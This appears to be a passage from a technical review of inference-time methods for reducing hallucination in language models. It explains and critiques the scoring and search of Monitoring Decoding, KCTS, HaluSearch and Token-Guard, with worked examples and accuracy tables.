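| 1 | city | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.080 | kept |
| 2 | is Sydney | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.105 | pruned |
| 2 | is Canberra | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.373 | kept |
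| 2 | city is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.171 | kept |
| 2 | city, (comma) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.125 | pruned |
| 3 | is Canberra, (comma) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.448 | kept, then dropped |
| 3 | is Canberra. (full stop) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.473 | chosen |
| 3 | city is Sydney | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.175 | pruned |
| 3 | city is Canberra | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.421 | pruned |

The answer now reads "its capital is Canberra." The search prunes nothing at the first level because there are only two candidates and it has room to keep both. This helps because a wording that looks slightly worse at first, such as "city," can still turn out better after one more step.

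The published description is somewhat unclear about the score used for pruning. Chang and colleagues say they keep the paths with the best scores, which suggests a sum over the path, as in the table. Their pseudocode, read literally, scores only the newest token, given the path before it. At the last level, the search would then choose "city is Canberra", whose newest token has a ratio of 3.0, over "is Canberra" with its full stop. Both are true in this example, but if only the newest token counts, earlier tokens affect the result only through pruning, and the weights have no effect because all candidates at one level share the same weight.

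When ratios are added up, one token that the reference model strongly favours can make up for an error right after it. For example, after the same ten-token prefix, a path with ratios of 1.0, 3.0 and 0.05 scores 0.377, while a path with three ratios of 1.0 scores 0.274. Adding the logarithms of the ratios instead would give the second path the higher score.

The search also scores only the tokens on the branch and never generates a trial continuation to see where a path leads. It can't return to a block that has already passed, so if the base model opens with a wrong "Yes" and the monitor misses it, later searches can only choose among continuations of that answer. The program doesn't test the rebuilt block against the threshold, so it accepts the best candidate even when all of them are bad.

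The design offers some protection for a block that was already correct. Because the base model decodes greedily, its original tokens are the first candidates the tree considers, and the search can select the original wording again if its path survives pruning. How often this happens depends on the selection rule.

### Choosing by ratio

The monitor uses the same ratio to flag tokens and to choose their replacements. The ratio makes sense for detection because the token is already fixed, and a low ratio shows that a better-informed model would have been less sure of it. In the tree, the program has to pick one token from several, and the token with the highest ratio may not be the best one.

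Suppose the base model gives one candidate token a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.6. The ratio of reference to base probability is 0.75. A second candidate gets 0.05 from the base model and 0.10 from the reference model, a ratio of 2. The search ranks the second candidate higher, although both models give the first a much higher probability (six times as high in the reference model). A poor token can score well because the ratio depends only on how much the base model underrates a token relative to the reference model.

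*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem. To generate text that a large model (OPT-13B) favours and a small one (OPT-125M) doesn't, it scores tokens by the difference between the models' log-probabilities, which ranks them in the same order as the probability ratio. In one case where "1961" and "Hawaii" were sensible continuations, the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary was "NetMessage". Its probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, a ratio of about 37,500. The opposite error also occurred, with easy tokens scoring too low. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was close to zero and bad continuations scored higher.

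Their remedy was a plausibility constraint, under which a token remains a candidate only if the large model gives it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, likewise warns that without such a constraint, a very small probability in any contrastive decoder's denominator can promote a word that the preferred model rates as implausible.

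Monitoring Decoding has a partial safeguard, since only the base model's top N tokens can enter the tree. This excludes "NetMessage", but the correct ending of "unicorn" can still lose. With N = 2, the search must consider a second candidate after "unic" even if the base model gives it a probability of only 0.001. If the reference model gives it 0.002, its ratio of 2 beats the correct ending's 1.0. A plausibility constraint would remove that candidate, but in the case of 0.10 against 0.6 it would keep the weaker token, whose probability is still more than a tenth of the favourite's.

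A simpler rule would use the ratio only to flag blocks, and choose among the candidates by the reference model's probability alone. In the Australian example this also selects Canberra, and in the case of 0.8 against 0.05 it keeps the token that both models prefer. Chang and colleagues report no comparison between the two rules. Their accuracy results suggest that bad choices by the ratio are too rare to cancel the benefit of the search, at least where the score depends on a name or a final number. None of their tests measures fluency, where wrong choices for easy words would show most clearly.

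### Accuracy

The main experiment paired three base models with larger reference models from the same families: Llama-2-7B-Chat with Llama-2-70B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-27B. The base models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards.

Chang and colleagues used four sets of questions. They randomly chose 409 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tempt people into common misconceptions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, since a model could otherwise score well by declining to answer. They also drew 1,200 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. For these two sets, an answer counted as correct if any part of it exactly matched an accepted answer. They used all 1,319 test problems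 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one solved example in the prompt. The table gives percentages for greedy decoding and Monitoring Decoding, and its TruthfulQA column combines truth and informativeness.

| Base model | Decoding | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Greedy | 37.9 | 64.8 | 36.6 | 24.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Monitoring | 44.1 | 72.1 | 40.5 | 27.5 |
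| Llama-3-8B | Greedy | 42.4 | 72.4 | 39.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Monitoring | 46.1 | 80.8 | 47.4 | 85.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Greedy | 43.6 | 54.0 | 23.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Monitoring | 50.2 | 64.6 | 31.0 | 79.9 |

Every comparison favours the search. On TriviaQA the gains of 7 to 11 percentage points are well beyond chance for a sample of 1,200. For Llama-2-7B they amount to about 88 more correct answers. The largest gain, 19 points for Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, is about 250 more problems solved. (Chang and colleagues describe it as a 31% improvement, which is relative to the greedy score.)

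The TruthfulQA results are less certain. With 409 questions, two independent runs would need to differ by nearly 7 points to rule out chance with reasonable confidence, and the three gains are 6.2, 3.7 and 6.6 points. Both methods answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences, but the paper gives only totals. The totals for Gemma-2-2B also contain an error. If 54.7% of its answers were true and 96.8% were informative, at least 51.5% must have been both, but the paper reports 50.2%. If anything, this error understates the gain.

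Chang and colleagues also ran five other methods meant to improve answers without training, including DoLa, which contrasts a model's early and late layers, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, and several methods that generate multiple answers and look for agreement. Monitoring Decoding scored highest on all four tests for every base model. On TriviaQA, the next-best method reached 66.8% with Llama-2-7B, 77.0% with Llama-3-8B and 56.3% with Gemma-2-2B. On GSM8K, none of the five improved on greedy decoding, and some did far worse. Integrative Decoding, one of the agreement methods, lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 24.2% to 10.9%.

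None of those rivals had access to a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter model that checks its own work is limited to what it already contains, while Monitoring Decoding also uses a 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison therefore shows that the combination beats the small model alone, but not how much of the lead comes from the tree. The comparison with greedy decoding is similarly limited, because Monitoring Decoding took 5.7 times as long per token in the paper's own timing test. Huang argues that any method allowed to revisit its errors should be compared with one given the same budget of tokens or time.

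### How much comes from the larger model?

Chang and colleagues don't report how well the reference models do on these questions alone, so we can't tell how much of their advantage the small models gain through the search. Other published scores give a rough idea. Meta's Llama 3 model card lists TriviaQA scores for both Llama families, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) includes scores for the older Gemma-2 models. The next table compares the gain from Monitoring Decoding with the published gap between the small and the large model.

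| Base model and test | Gain from the search | Published scores, small and large model | Gap | Gain as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 7.3 | 72.1 and 87.5 | 15.4 | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 8.4 | 78.5 and 89.7 | 11.2 | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B, TriviaQA | 10.6 | 60.2 and 83.8 | 23.6 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B, NQ | 8.0 | 17.2 and 34.7 | 17.5 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 19.0 | 62.6 and 91.1 | 28.5 | 67% |

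The shares are approximate because the TriviaQA and NQ scores come from the models before instruction tuning, with five examples in the prompt, and the scoring rules differ. The GSM8K row is more reliable because its scores come from the instruction-tuned models, and the small model's published score of 62.6% is close to the 60.9% that Chang and colleagues measured.

On these numbers, the search recovers roughly 45% to 75% of the larger model's advantage while the small model still supplies every token. That is a good result if the gains come from the reference model, and it also explains why Gemma-2-2B improved so much on GSM8K, where the gap was widest. The results don't settle whether a user who can run the larger model should simply let it answer. Even the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 scored 88.1% on GSM8K, above the 79.9% of the small model with its 27-billion-parameter monitor.

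The published ablations vary one setting at a time but keep the same monitor and the same kind of tree throughout. Two further runs would show what the tree contributes. The first would test the search alone by keeping the tree but scoring its branches with the base model's own signals. The second would test the reference model alone by removing the tree and letting the reference model overrule single tokens.

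### Varying the settings

Chang and colleagues varied the number of candidates N and the threshold setting γ0 on TriviaQA. Accuracy rose sharply between N = 1 and the next few settings, and levelled off above six. With N = 1 the tree has a single path made of the base model's first choices, which is the same as greedy decoding, so the sharp rise comes from having any alternatives at all. Accuracy levelled off because the program kept only two paths however many it scored, and so pruned most of the extra candidates immediately. Chang and colleagues conclude that a larger N helps little without a larger K, though they don't report testing this. They used N = 2 for the main results, the smallest value that offers a choice.

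The choice of threshold mattered less than the monitor's formula might suggest. At γ0 = 0, every block passes and the method reduces to greedy decoding. Every threshold tested above zero gave higher accuracy than greedy decoding, which is reassuring for anyone picking a value without tuning. This fits the idea that wrong answers to trivia questions often produce low ratios on several tokens in a row. But the result comes from one set of questions with short answers. In a long biography, where a wrong date sits among words both models agree on, a low threshold would be more likely to let the date through.

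Reproducing the experiments takes some guesswork. The main text gives the search depth as K = 3, but elsewhere K is the number of paths kept. The appendix gives K = 2 and a depth of m = 3. These are probably the values used, since the ablation also mentions keeping only the top two paths. The list of settings includes no value for γ0.

### How much of the text does the search rewrite?

The case for targeting a few crucial tokens depends on how many tokens the program actually has to regenerate. The average share varied a good deal:

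| Base model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.3% | 27.0% | 15.7% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.3% | 17.9% | 35.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.2% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 14.6% |

In the accompanying text, Chang and colleagues write that the program resampled only 10.1% of tokens on TriviaQA while performance improved by 11.6%. The 11.6% is Llama-3-8B's relative gain on TriviaQA, but the 10.1% is the share of its tokens resampled on GSM8K. On TriviaQA, the program resampled 17.9% of its tokens.

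The program rebuilt 10% to 39% of the answer. The low figure supports the idea that a few tokens decide the outcome, but the high figure fits it less well. Both overstate the number of suspicious tokens, because the program uses tree search to rebuild a whole block of three tokens even if only one is suspicious. If each failed block contained a single suspicious token, about 3% to 13% of tokens would have set off a search. Some rebuilt blocks may also have come back unchanged.

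Regenerating more tokens did not always bring a larger improvement. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B gained 19 points with 14.6% of its tokens regenerated, while Llama-2-7B gained 3.3 points with 29.6% regenerated. Some of the flags probably have nothing to do with truth. A large model and a small one differ in phrasing as well as in knowledge, so a block that opens an answer in a style the reference model rarely uses will have low ratios even if every word is correct. Huang raises a similar concern about decoders that contrast a model with a weakened version of itself, since the weakened version may have lost ordinary language ability as well as whatever the method was meant to isolate.

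### When the reference model lacks the fact

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor has nothing to check against when a fact is missing from the reference model's training data. The search can then replace a true answer with a false one, because the ratio doesn't distinguish a reference model that lacks the fact from one that favors a different answer. Suppose the base model correctly gives an obscure writer's birthplace with a probability of 0.90, while the reference model, which never learned it, spreads its probability over many towns and gives the right one 0.20. The ratio is 0.22, which can be enough to flag the block. If the base model's second choice is a nearby city at 0.02, and the reference model gives that city 0.05, its ratio is 2.5 and the search replaces the correct birthplace with the wrong city.

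When both models have learned the same falsehood, the ratio stays near 1 and the method makes no correction. This is a particular risk for two models from the same family, which are likely to share much of their training data. Tan and colleagues found that models from different families often repeat different errors, but Chang and colleagues tested only pairs from the same family. Pairing models from different families would usually require a way to match their different sets of tokens.

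The right token must also be on the base model's list. With N = 2, the search can't select Canberra if the base model ranks it third, behind Sydney and Melbourne, however highly the reference model scores it. A larger N helps only if the right answer is near the top of the base model's ranking, and for the obscure facts that Sadi and colleagues studied, the base models had hardly any correct information to rank. Chang and colleagues suggest adding an external collection of documents for facts the reference model lacks. To correct the Canberra case, such a collection would have to supply new candidates as well as score the existing ones.

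## How do other tree searches score and expand their branches?

Monitoring Decoding scores a branch by the tokens already on it, so an opening that contains no error scores well even if it usually leads to one. Two other systems use Monte Carlo tree search to estimate how a branch will end before they commit to it. *KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives the verifier a document to check the text against. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rate the answers without a document. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) scores the text from the base model's own probabilities and hidden states, without a trained verifier.

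### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs, which sample some of the ways a game might continue because they cannot examine every sequence of moves. In their survey of search methods, Wei and colleagues consider it well suited to tasks where scores are noisy or available only at the end. Writing factual text is such a task, because a sentence is often neither true nor false until it is complete.

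The root of the tree is the text written so far, and every other node adds a token or a sentence. The program repeats four steps, and each round is called a simulation.

1. Select. Starting at the root, move to the child with the highest selection score, and continue down until reaching a node that has no children yet.
2. Expand. Ask the base model for likely continuations of that node and add them as its children.
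3. Evaluate. Estimate how good the answer will be if it continues from this node. The program can let the model finish the answer and score the result, which is called a rollout, or it can score the unfinished text directly.
4. Back up. Include the result in the running average of every node on the path back to the root.

In KCTS, the selection score of a node i is essentially

score(i) = V_i + c · P_i · √N / (1 + n_i)

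Here V_i is the average result of the simulations through the node, P_i is the probability the base model gives the node, n_i is its visit count, and N is its parent's visit count. (The printed formula divides V_i by n_i a second time, which looks like a mistake.) The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second adds a bonus, scaled by the constant c, for branches the search has rarely visited.

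In the Australian example, the base model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Sydney", 0.4 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Melbourne". Suppose that c is 1, the root starts with one visit, and the verifier can check answers against an atlas. The table shows the selection scores in four simulations, using verifier results made up for illustration.

| Simulation | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Text evaluated | Result |
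|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Sydney | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.14 | Canberra | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 0.17 | Canberra, | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.20 | Canberra, not | 0.7 |

The first simulation tries Sydney, the token the base model prefers, because the search has no results yet. Sydney scores only 0.1, so the second simulation tries Canberra, and the next two explore what might follow it. Canberra now has three visits and an average score of 0.8, while Sydney has one visit. If the search stops here, the program writes the most visited token, Canberra, and starts a new search from there. If it continued and Canberra's average stayed at 0.8, Sydney's bonus would grow until the twelfth simulation tried it again. Monitoring Decoding, by contrast, never returns to a branch it has pruned.

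Averaging is only one way to back up results. Wei and colleagues list the maximum as typical for writing code, where unit tests are reliable, and the minimum for knowledge tasks, where one false claim spoils the answer. HaluSearch, by Cheng and colleagues, and KCTS both use the average. Each result in their trees covers all the text up to that point, so an early error still lowers a branch's score. But the average describes a typical continuation, which the search will not pick. A branch with one excellent ending and four poor ones can have a lower average than a branch with five mediocre endings, although the search could have chosen the excellent one. The maximum would avoid this if the verifier were reliable, but with an unreliable verifier it would favour whichever ending the verifier had overrated the most.

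### KCTS: checking each token against a document

KCTS was an early use of this search against hallucination. Its base model was Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, and its tasks were to continue a conversation using a given piece of text from Wikipedia and to summarise a news article. It therefore targets faithfulness errors. The ideal output y for a prompt x and a document k is the text that maximises

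P(y | x) · f(y, k)

where P is the base model's probability and f is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the document supports the text.

Whether a text is supported is easiest to judge once it is complete, but the search has to compare unfinished texts. Completing each one with a rollout would solve this, but rollouts take a lot of computation and their results vary widely between samples. Choi and colleagues trained the classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one would be supported. The program considers the base model's 50 most likely tokens at each node and runs 50 simulations before writing each token.

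#### Finding where support is lost

The main difficulty was labelling the training examples. Suppose the document names Canberra as the capital and a reply reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a port city". An earlier method, FUDGE, cut training texts at random points and gave each fragment the label of the whole text. If it cut this reply after "Australia", it would label a harmless fragment as unsupported. Another method, NADO, labelled every token in the reply as unsupported, so its classifier could learn to associate "The capital of Australia" with error.

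Choi and colleagues labelled each token 1 until the first unsupported one, and 0 from there to the end. In the example, the zeros start at "Sydney". They call this reward inflection point approximation, or RIPA, and based it on the snowballing result of Zhang and colleagues. Later tokens get 0 even if they are harmless in themselves, because no continuation can make the whole text supported again. In the tree, these low scores lower the branch's average, so later simulations go to other branches.

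No large collection of text with such labels existed, so Choi and colleagues created errors artificially. They paired some genuine replies with a document on another subject and labelled every token 0. They cut other replies at a random point, used Flan-T5-XL to finish them at a temperature of 1.4, which encourages mistakes, and labelled only the new ending 0. For the conversation task, this produced about 18,800 unsupported examples to use alongside 20,000 genuine ones.

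These labels are only roughly right. An automatic evaluator gave the original replies an average support score of 0.95 and those with new endings 0.63, so some endings labelled as errors were probably supported. The error label also starts where the researchers cut the text, which may be several words before anything false appears, so the classifier learns only roughly where the error is.

Verifiers for step-by-step reasoning now commonly train on a similar principle. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that the training solutions stop at the first wrong step, so the verifier learns the probability that each step is right if all the earlier ones were. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every step so far is right, which the KCTS classifier estimates directly. If each of ten steps has a 95% probability of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only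 about 60%.

#### What the classifier and the tree each contributed

The KCTS experiments test both classifiers with and without a tree, a comparison that is missing for Monitoring Decoding. Without a tree, the program multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's score and picks the token with the highest product. The table shows ratings from UniEval, an automatic evaluator, of how well the document supports the text.

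| Labels used to train the classifier | Conversation, no tree | Conversation, tree | Summaries, no tree | Summaries, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cuts | 83.5 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| Zeros from the first error | 87.9 | 91.8 | 96.6 | 96.0 |

Flan-T5-XL alone scored 75.7 on conversations and 86.0 on summaries. Better labels raised the score by 1.8 to 7.9 points in all four comparisons. Tree search added nearly 4 points in two comparisons and made little difference in the other two. On summaries, the better classifier scored slightly higher without tree search. So most of the improvement came from the verifier, and how much looking ahead helped depended on the task.

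In another experiment, Choi and colleagues used the search only for the first few tokens of a reply and then let the base model continue by ordinary sampling. The support rating was 85.9 with 5 searched tokens, 90.0 with 16, and 91.8 with all 32. Searching the first five tokens brought more than 60% of the improvement over the base model. A well-supported opening makes a supported ending more likely, which is the reverse of snowballing.

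Three people also rated 100 conversations on a scale from 1 to 3. The average score for how well the replies were supported was 1.95 for the base model, 2.37 for KCTS and 2.62 for ChatGPT. The raters found KCTS more fluent than the base model, although its UniEval score for naturalness was lower (62.3 against 71.7). Two of the three raters were authors of the paper, so the ratings are weak evidence of small differences.

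In all these tests, KCTS had the right document from the start, and it does not check whether that document is true. The search can also fail with an accurate document if the document does not address the question. In one example, a user asked whether fish protein powder tastes good, and the document covered only its purity and processing. KCTS answered that the powder tastes good.

*KNOT-MCTS* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) needs neither a supplied document nor a trained classifier. The program searches Google with the question and picks ten relevant snippets. It then runs full rollouts and uses a small sentence-comparison model to score each one by how close its meaning is to the snippets and the question. With GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, adding the snippets to the prompt raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points,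 and the tree search raised it by a further 0.7 to 3.9. The highest accuracy was only 26.8%. The researchers also used sentence similarity to match each free-text answer to one of the options, so the evaluation may favour a search that optimises similarity. Similarity is also a poor test of a single wrong name, because most such measures rate "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as close in meaning to "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

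### HaluSearch: rating whole answers

HaluSearch builds its tree from sentences and targets factuality errors when the model has no document to consult. Cheng and colleagues assume that a model often knows a fact but fails to use it when it answers in one pass. If so, exploring several lines of thought could lead the model to use the fact.

The selection score leaves out the base model's probability:

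score(i) = V_i + w · √(ln N / n_i)

The constant w is 0.4. At each chosen node, the base model samples ten possible next sentences, then completes the answer five times from each. A verifier rates the completed answers, and the average rating becomes the sentence's initial value. The search stops after 20 simulations, or earlier if a complete answer gets a good enough rating. The program then follows the highest-valued sentences from the root to the end.

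The verifier rates the risk of hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (very high) and is instructed not to penalize an answer for being incomplete. Since the selection score favours high values, the program must reverse this scale, but the paper does not describe how. The size of the scale also matters, because after 20 visits to the parent, a sentence visited once has a bonus of only 0.4 × √(ln 20) = 0.69. If the program uses the five-point scale without shrinking it, a sentence rated a full point worse than its rival will hardly ever be selected again.

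One of the paper's examples shows what the rollouts contribute. When asked whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times, the base model proposed the sentence "No, unicorns were not easily caught in medieval times", which got a rating of 3. It isn't strictly false, but it can lead to a continuation about where unicorns lived. An alternative sentence, saying that unicorns were mythical creatures, got a rating of 1 and led to the answer that nobody caught them because they do not exist.

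#### Results

The base models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and the verifier in the main experiment was GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues also trained each base model to be its own verifier, using GPT-4's ratings of answers to 1,000 questions from HaluEval-QA and 500 from TruthfulQA. GPT-4 had access to the correct answers when rating, but the trained verifier does not. One version of the verifier gives only a rating, and another writes a short critique first. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 graded as correct when given the reference answer.

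| Base model | Method | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct answer | 35.6 | 24.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best-of-20, GPT-4 verifier | 37.8 | 43.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search, GPT-4 verifier | 45.4 | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search, own rating | 42.6 | 45.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search, own critique and rating | 46.2 | 50.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Direct answer | 34.0 | 26.5 | 5.5 |
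| Qwen2-7B | Best-of-20, GPT-4 verifier | 39.0 | 37.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Search, GPT-4 verifier | 43.7 | 45.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Search, own rating | 40.4 | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Search, own critique and rating | 42.8 | 50.5 | 8.5 |

With GPT-4 as the verifier, the search also beat every other method on three Chinese test sets, by 1 to 8 percentage points.

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. The TruthfulQA scores are mostly multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions. Llama's 4-point lead over best-of-20 would then be eight answers. The 7.6-point lead on HaluEval-QA is more convincing because the scores there suggest about 500 questions. But best-of-20 rates only 20 complete answers, while 20 simulations, with ten sentences per simulation and five rollouts per sentence, can produce 1,000. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead comes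 from the tree and how much from having more answers to choose from.

The results with a trained verifier matter more in practice, because they show that an 8-billion-parameter model can rate its own answers well enough to guide a search. Writing a critique before rating an answer helped in every case. But the verifier's training questions came from the same benchmarks, HaluEval-QA and TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions it had not trained on, Qwen2-7B got 12.5% right with GPT-4 as the verifier, 8.5% with its own critique, and 5.5% without any search. These results are expected if the base model lacks most of the facts, because it cannot recognise a right answer that it does not know, and even GPT-4 can only choose among the answers it proposes.

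#### Switching between fast and slow

To avoid wasteful searches, HaluSearch uses a switch, which is another trained copy of the base model. The switch first decides whether a question needs a search. If so, it decides at each selected node whether to generate one next sentence (fast) or several (slow). Cheng and colleagues trained the switch on questions the base model had answered wrongly without a search, and on tree nodes whose hallucination rating exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the slow mode less frequent.

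With slow generation throughout, accuracy on HaluEval-QA was 42.6% and an answer took 53.3 seconds on average. At the highest threshold, accuracy was 37.6% and the average time was 25.4 seconds. These figures appear to be for Llama-3.1-8B, which is right 35.6% of the time when it answers directly. The faster setting therefore loses 5 of the 7 points gained by searching, though the paper describes the decrease as slight. The switch saves time mainly by giving up the benefit of searching, and it seems only moderately good at identifying the questions that need a search.

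### Token-Guard: scoring with the base model's own signals

Token-Guard filters tokens as the base model proposes them, joins the accepted ones into segments, repairs weak segments, and assembles an answer from the remaining segments. It uses no second model, trained classifier or rollouts. It is less of a tree search than the other two because it never passes a result from a later node back to an earlier one.

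For each candidate token, the program takes the hidden state h from the model's second-to-last layer and compares it with the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. The token's score is

F = 0.6 · cos(h, average of earlier h) + 0.4 · P

where P is the token's probability and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. For the first token of an answer, the comparison is with the average over the prompt. The program rejects tokens that score below 0.4 and appears to take the best of the rest. (Zhu and colleagues call F a hallucination score, but a higher value means a more reliable token.)

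A segment's score has three parts. Half the weight goes to the scores of its tokens, 0.3 to the smoothness of the hidden states from one token to the next, and 0.2 to the similarity between the segment and the prompt. What happens next depends on the total:

- At 0.75 or above, the program keeps the segment.
- Between 0.55 and 0.75, it finds the lowest-scoring token and has the base model rewrite that token and its two neighbours, using the text on both sides. It then scores the segment again, and makes up to three attempts.
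- Below 0.55, it discards the segment.

In the last stage the program groups the surviving segments by wording, builds candidate answers from them, and rates each answer for factual support (a) and logical flow (b). It combines the two ratings as ab / (a + b − ab) and accepts the answer at 0.7 or above, so an answer rated 0.8 on both fails with a combined score of 0.67. If the answer fails, the program adjusts the segment thresholds and tries again, and after two rounds it returns "cannot answer".

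Token-Guard gives higher-scoring tokens more weight within a segment, which makes a single wrong word harder to find. For example, four tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.4 average 0.80, but this weighting raises the segment's score to 0.83. Varshney and colleagues instead scored a concept by its least certain token. Token-Guard's repair step leaves later segments unchanged, which saves computation but keeps any text built on the error.

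#### Accuracy

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on seven question sets, usually with a supplied passage to answer from, such as a financial report, a medical abstract or an account of a football game. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. The table gives the average over the seven sets. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before answering. Guided decoding is a beam search in which the model rates its own steps.

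| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 44.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 34.6 | 45.1 |
| Guided decoding | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 54.0 |

Token-Guard's lead over guided decoding is 16.3 points with Llama and 8.2 with Qwen. The paper calls the 16.3 a relative improvement in per cent, but it is the difference between the two scores. In a separate comparison using Llama, Self-RAG, a method that retrieves evidence and critiques its own text, averaged 51.8, slightly higher than Token-Guard. Self-RAG did better on the financial and medical-abstract questions but worse on questions that require reasoning over a passage.

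Zhu and colleagues then removed one component at a time, testing Llama-3.1-8B on two of the seven datasets, RAGTruth and the history passages of DROP.

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 56.2 |
| Without the final assembly and check | 52.1 |
| Without segment scoring | 49.7 |
| Without the prompts | 43.9 |
| Without token scoring | 37.3 |
| Base model alone | 29.5 |

Token scoring made the largest difference, at 19 points, followed by the prompts at 12, well ahead of segment scoring. The prompts are instructions written for each set of questions, such as to begin with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", or to use only numbers and names from the passage. Such instructions can raise F1 without making an answer truer. If the reference answer is "61", the answer "It was 61 yards" is right but has an F1 of 40, and an instruction to give just the number would raise it to 100. Zhu and colleagues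 describe the prompts as part of Token-Guard, so the other methods may not have used the same ones. Running the base model with the prompts alone would show how much of Token-Guard's lead comes from them.

They tuned the settings on data from the same benchmarks, and the F1 of the chosen setting exactly matches the main result, which suggests that the tuning and test data overlapped. The overlap probably does not explain the lead, because they chose a relatively fast configuration over a slower one that reached 57.3, and even the worst setting they list, at 42.2, beats guided decoding.

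Token-Guard's results varied with model size. With Llama-3.2-3B on RAGTruth, it had an F1 of 15.7, compared with 32.7 for chain-of-thought prompting and 12.1 for the base model. Zhu and colleagues blame the long passages, which a small model handles badly. That may be part of the reason, but chain-of-thought prompting used the same model and passages, so Token-Guard's filtering seems to have kept the model from doing as well as it could. Token-Guard gave the 3-billion-parameter model its best scores on the other two datasets they tried, though on the history questions it beat the base model by less than a point. A model that they list as Llama-3.2-13B did best with Token-Guard on all three datasets, but it scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama on each, which does not support their statement that the method gains from larger models.

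### Can similarity to earlier text measure truth?

Most of a token's score depends on how well it fits the text before it. In the Australian example, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, which puts Sydney 0.04 ahead in the score. Canberra scores higher only if its cosine similarity to the earlier text is more than 0.067 higher than Sydney's. There is no obvious reason it would be, since both are Australian cities and would fit a sentence about Australia. If the answer had already mentioned the Opera House, Sydney would probably have the higher similarity.

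The threshold gives little extra protection, because any token with a cosine similarity of at least two thirds passes, even if its probability is close to zero. After an error, the wrong token becomes part of the average that later tokens have to match. A statement that builds on the error may therefore fit better than one that contradicts it, which would reward snowballing.

One of the failures reported in the paper illustrates the problem. A passage gave the religious make-up of Greater Manchester, including 0.2% Buddhist and 0.1% Sikh, and the question asked for the least prominent religion. Token-Guard answered "Buddhist". "Buddhist" and "Sikh" play almost the same role in the passage, so choosing between them requires comparing their percentages, and an average of hidden states is unlikely to preserve that comparison.

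The paper includes a proof that token scoring reduces hallucination, but the proof assumes that the score measures how likely a token is to be false. It then shows that making high-scoring tokens less probable lowers the expected score, which would be true of any score. Making long words less probable, for example, would lower the expected word length. The proof doesn't establish that similarity indicates truth, which has to be tested empirically.

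There is some evidence that scoring by similarity helps. Token-Guard did better than selection by probability alone on the four sets where Zhu and colleagues compared them. In three of their trial settings that differ only in the weight on similarity, F1 rose from 49.1 to 50.1 to 51.6 as the weight rose from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7. A likely explanation is that similarity keeps the answer on the subject. When a passage contains the answer, a model that stays close to the passage's subject and wording will often be right, and its answer will also share more words with the reference. Similarity is therefore a rough measure of relevance, which is useful for faithfulness but a poor guide to whether a statement is factually true.

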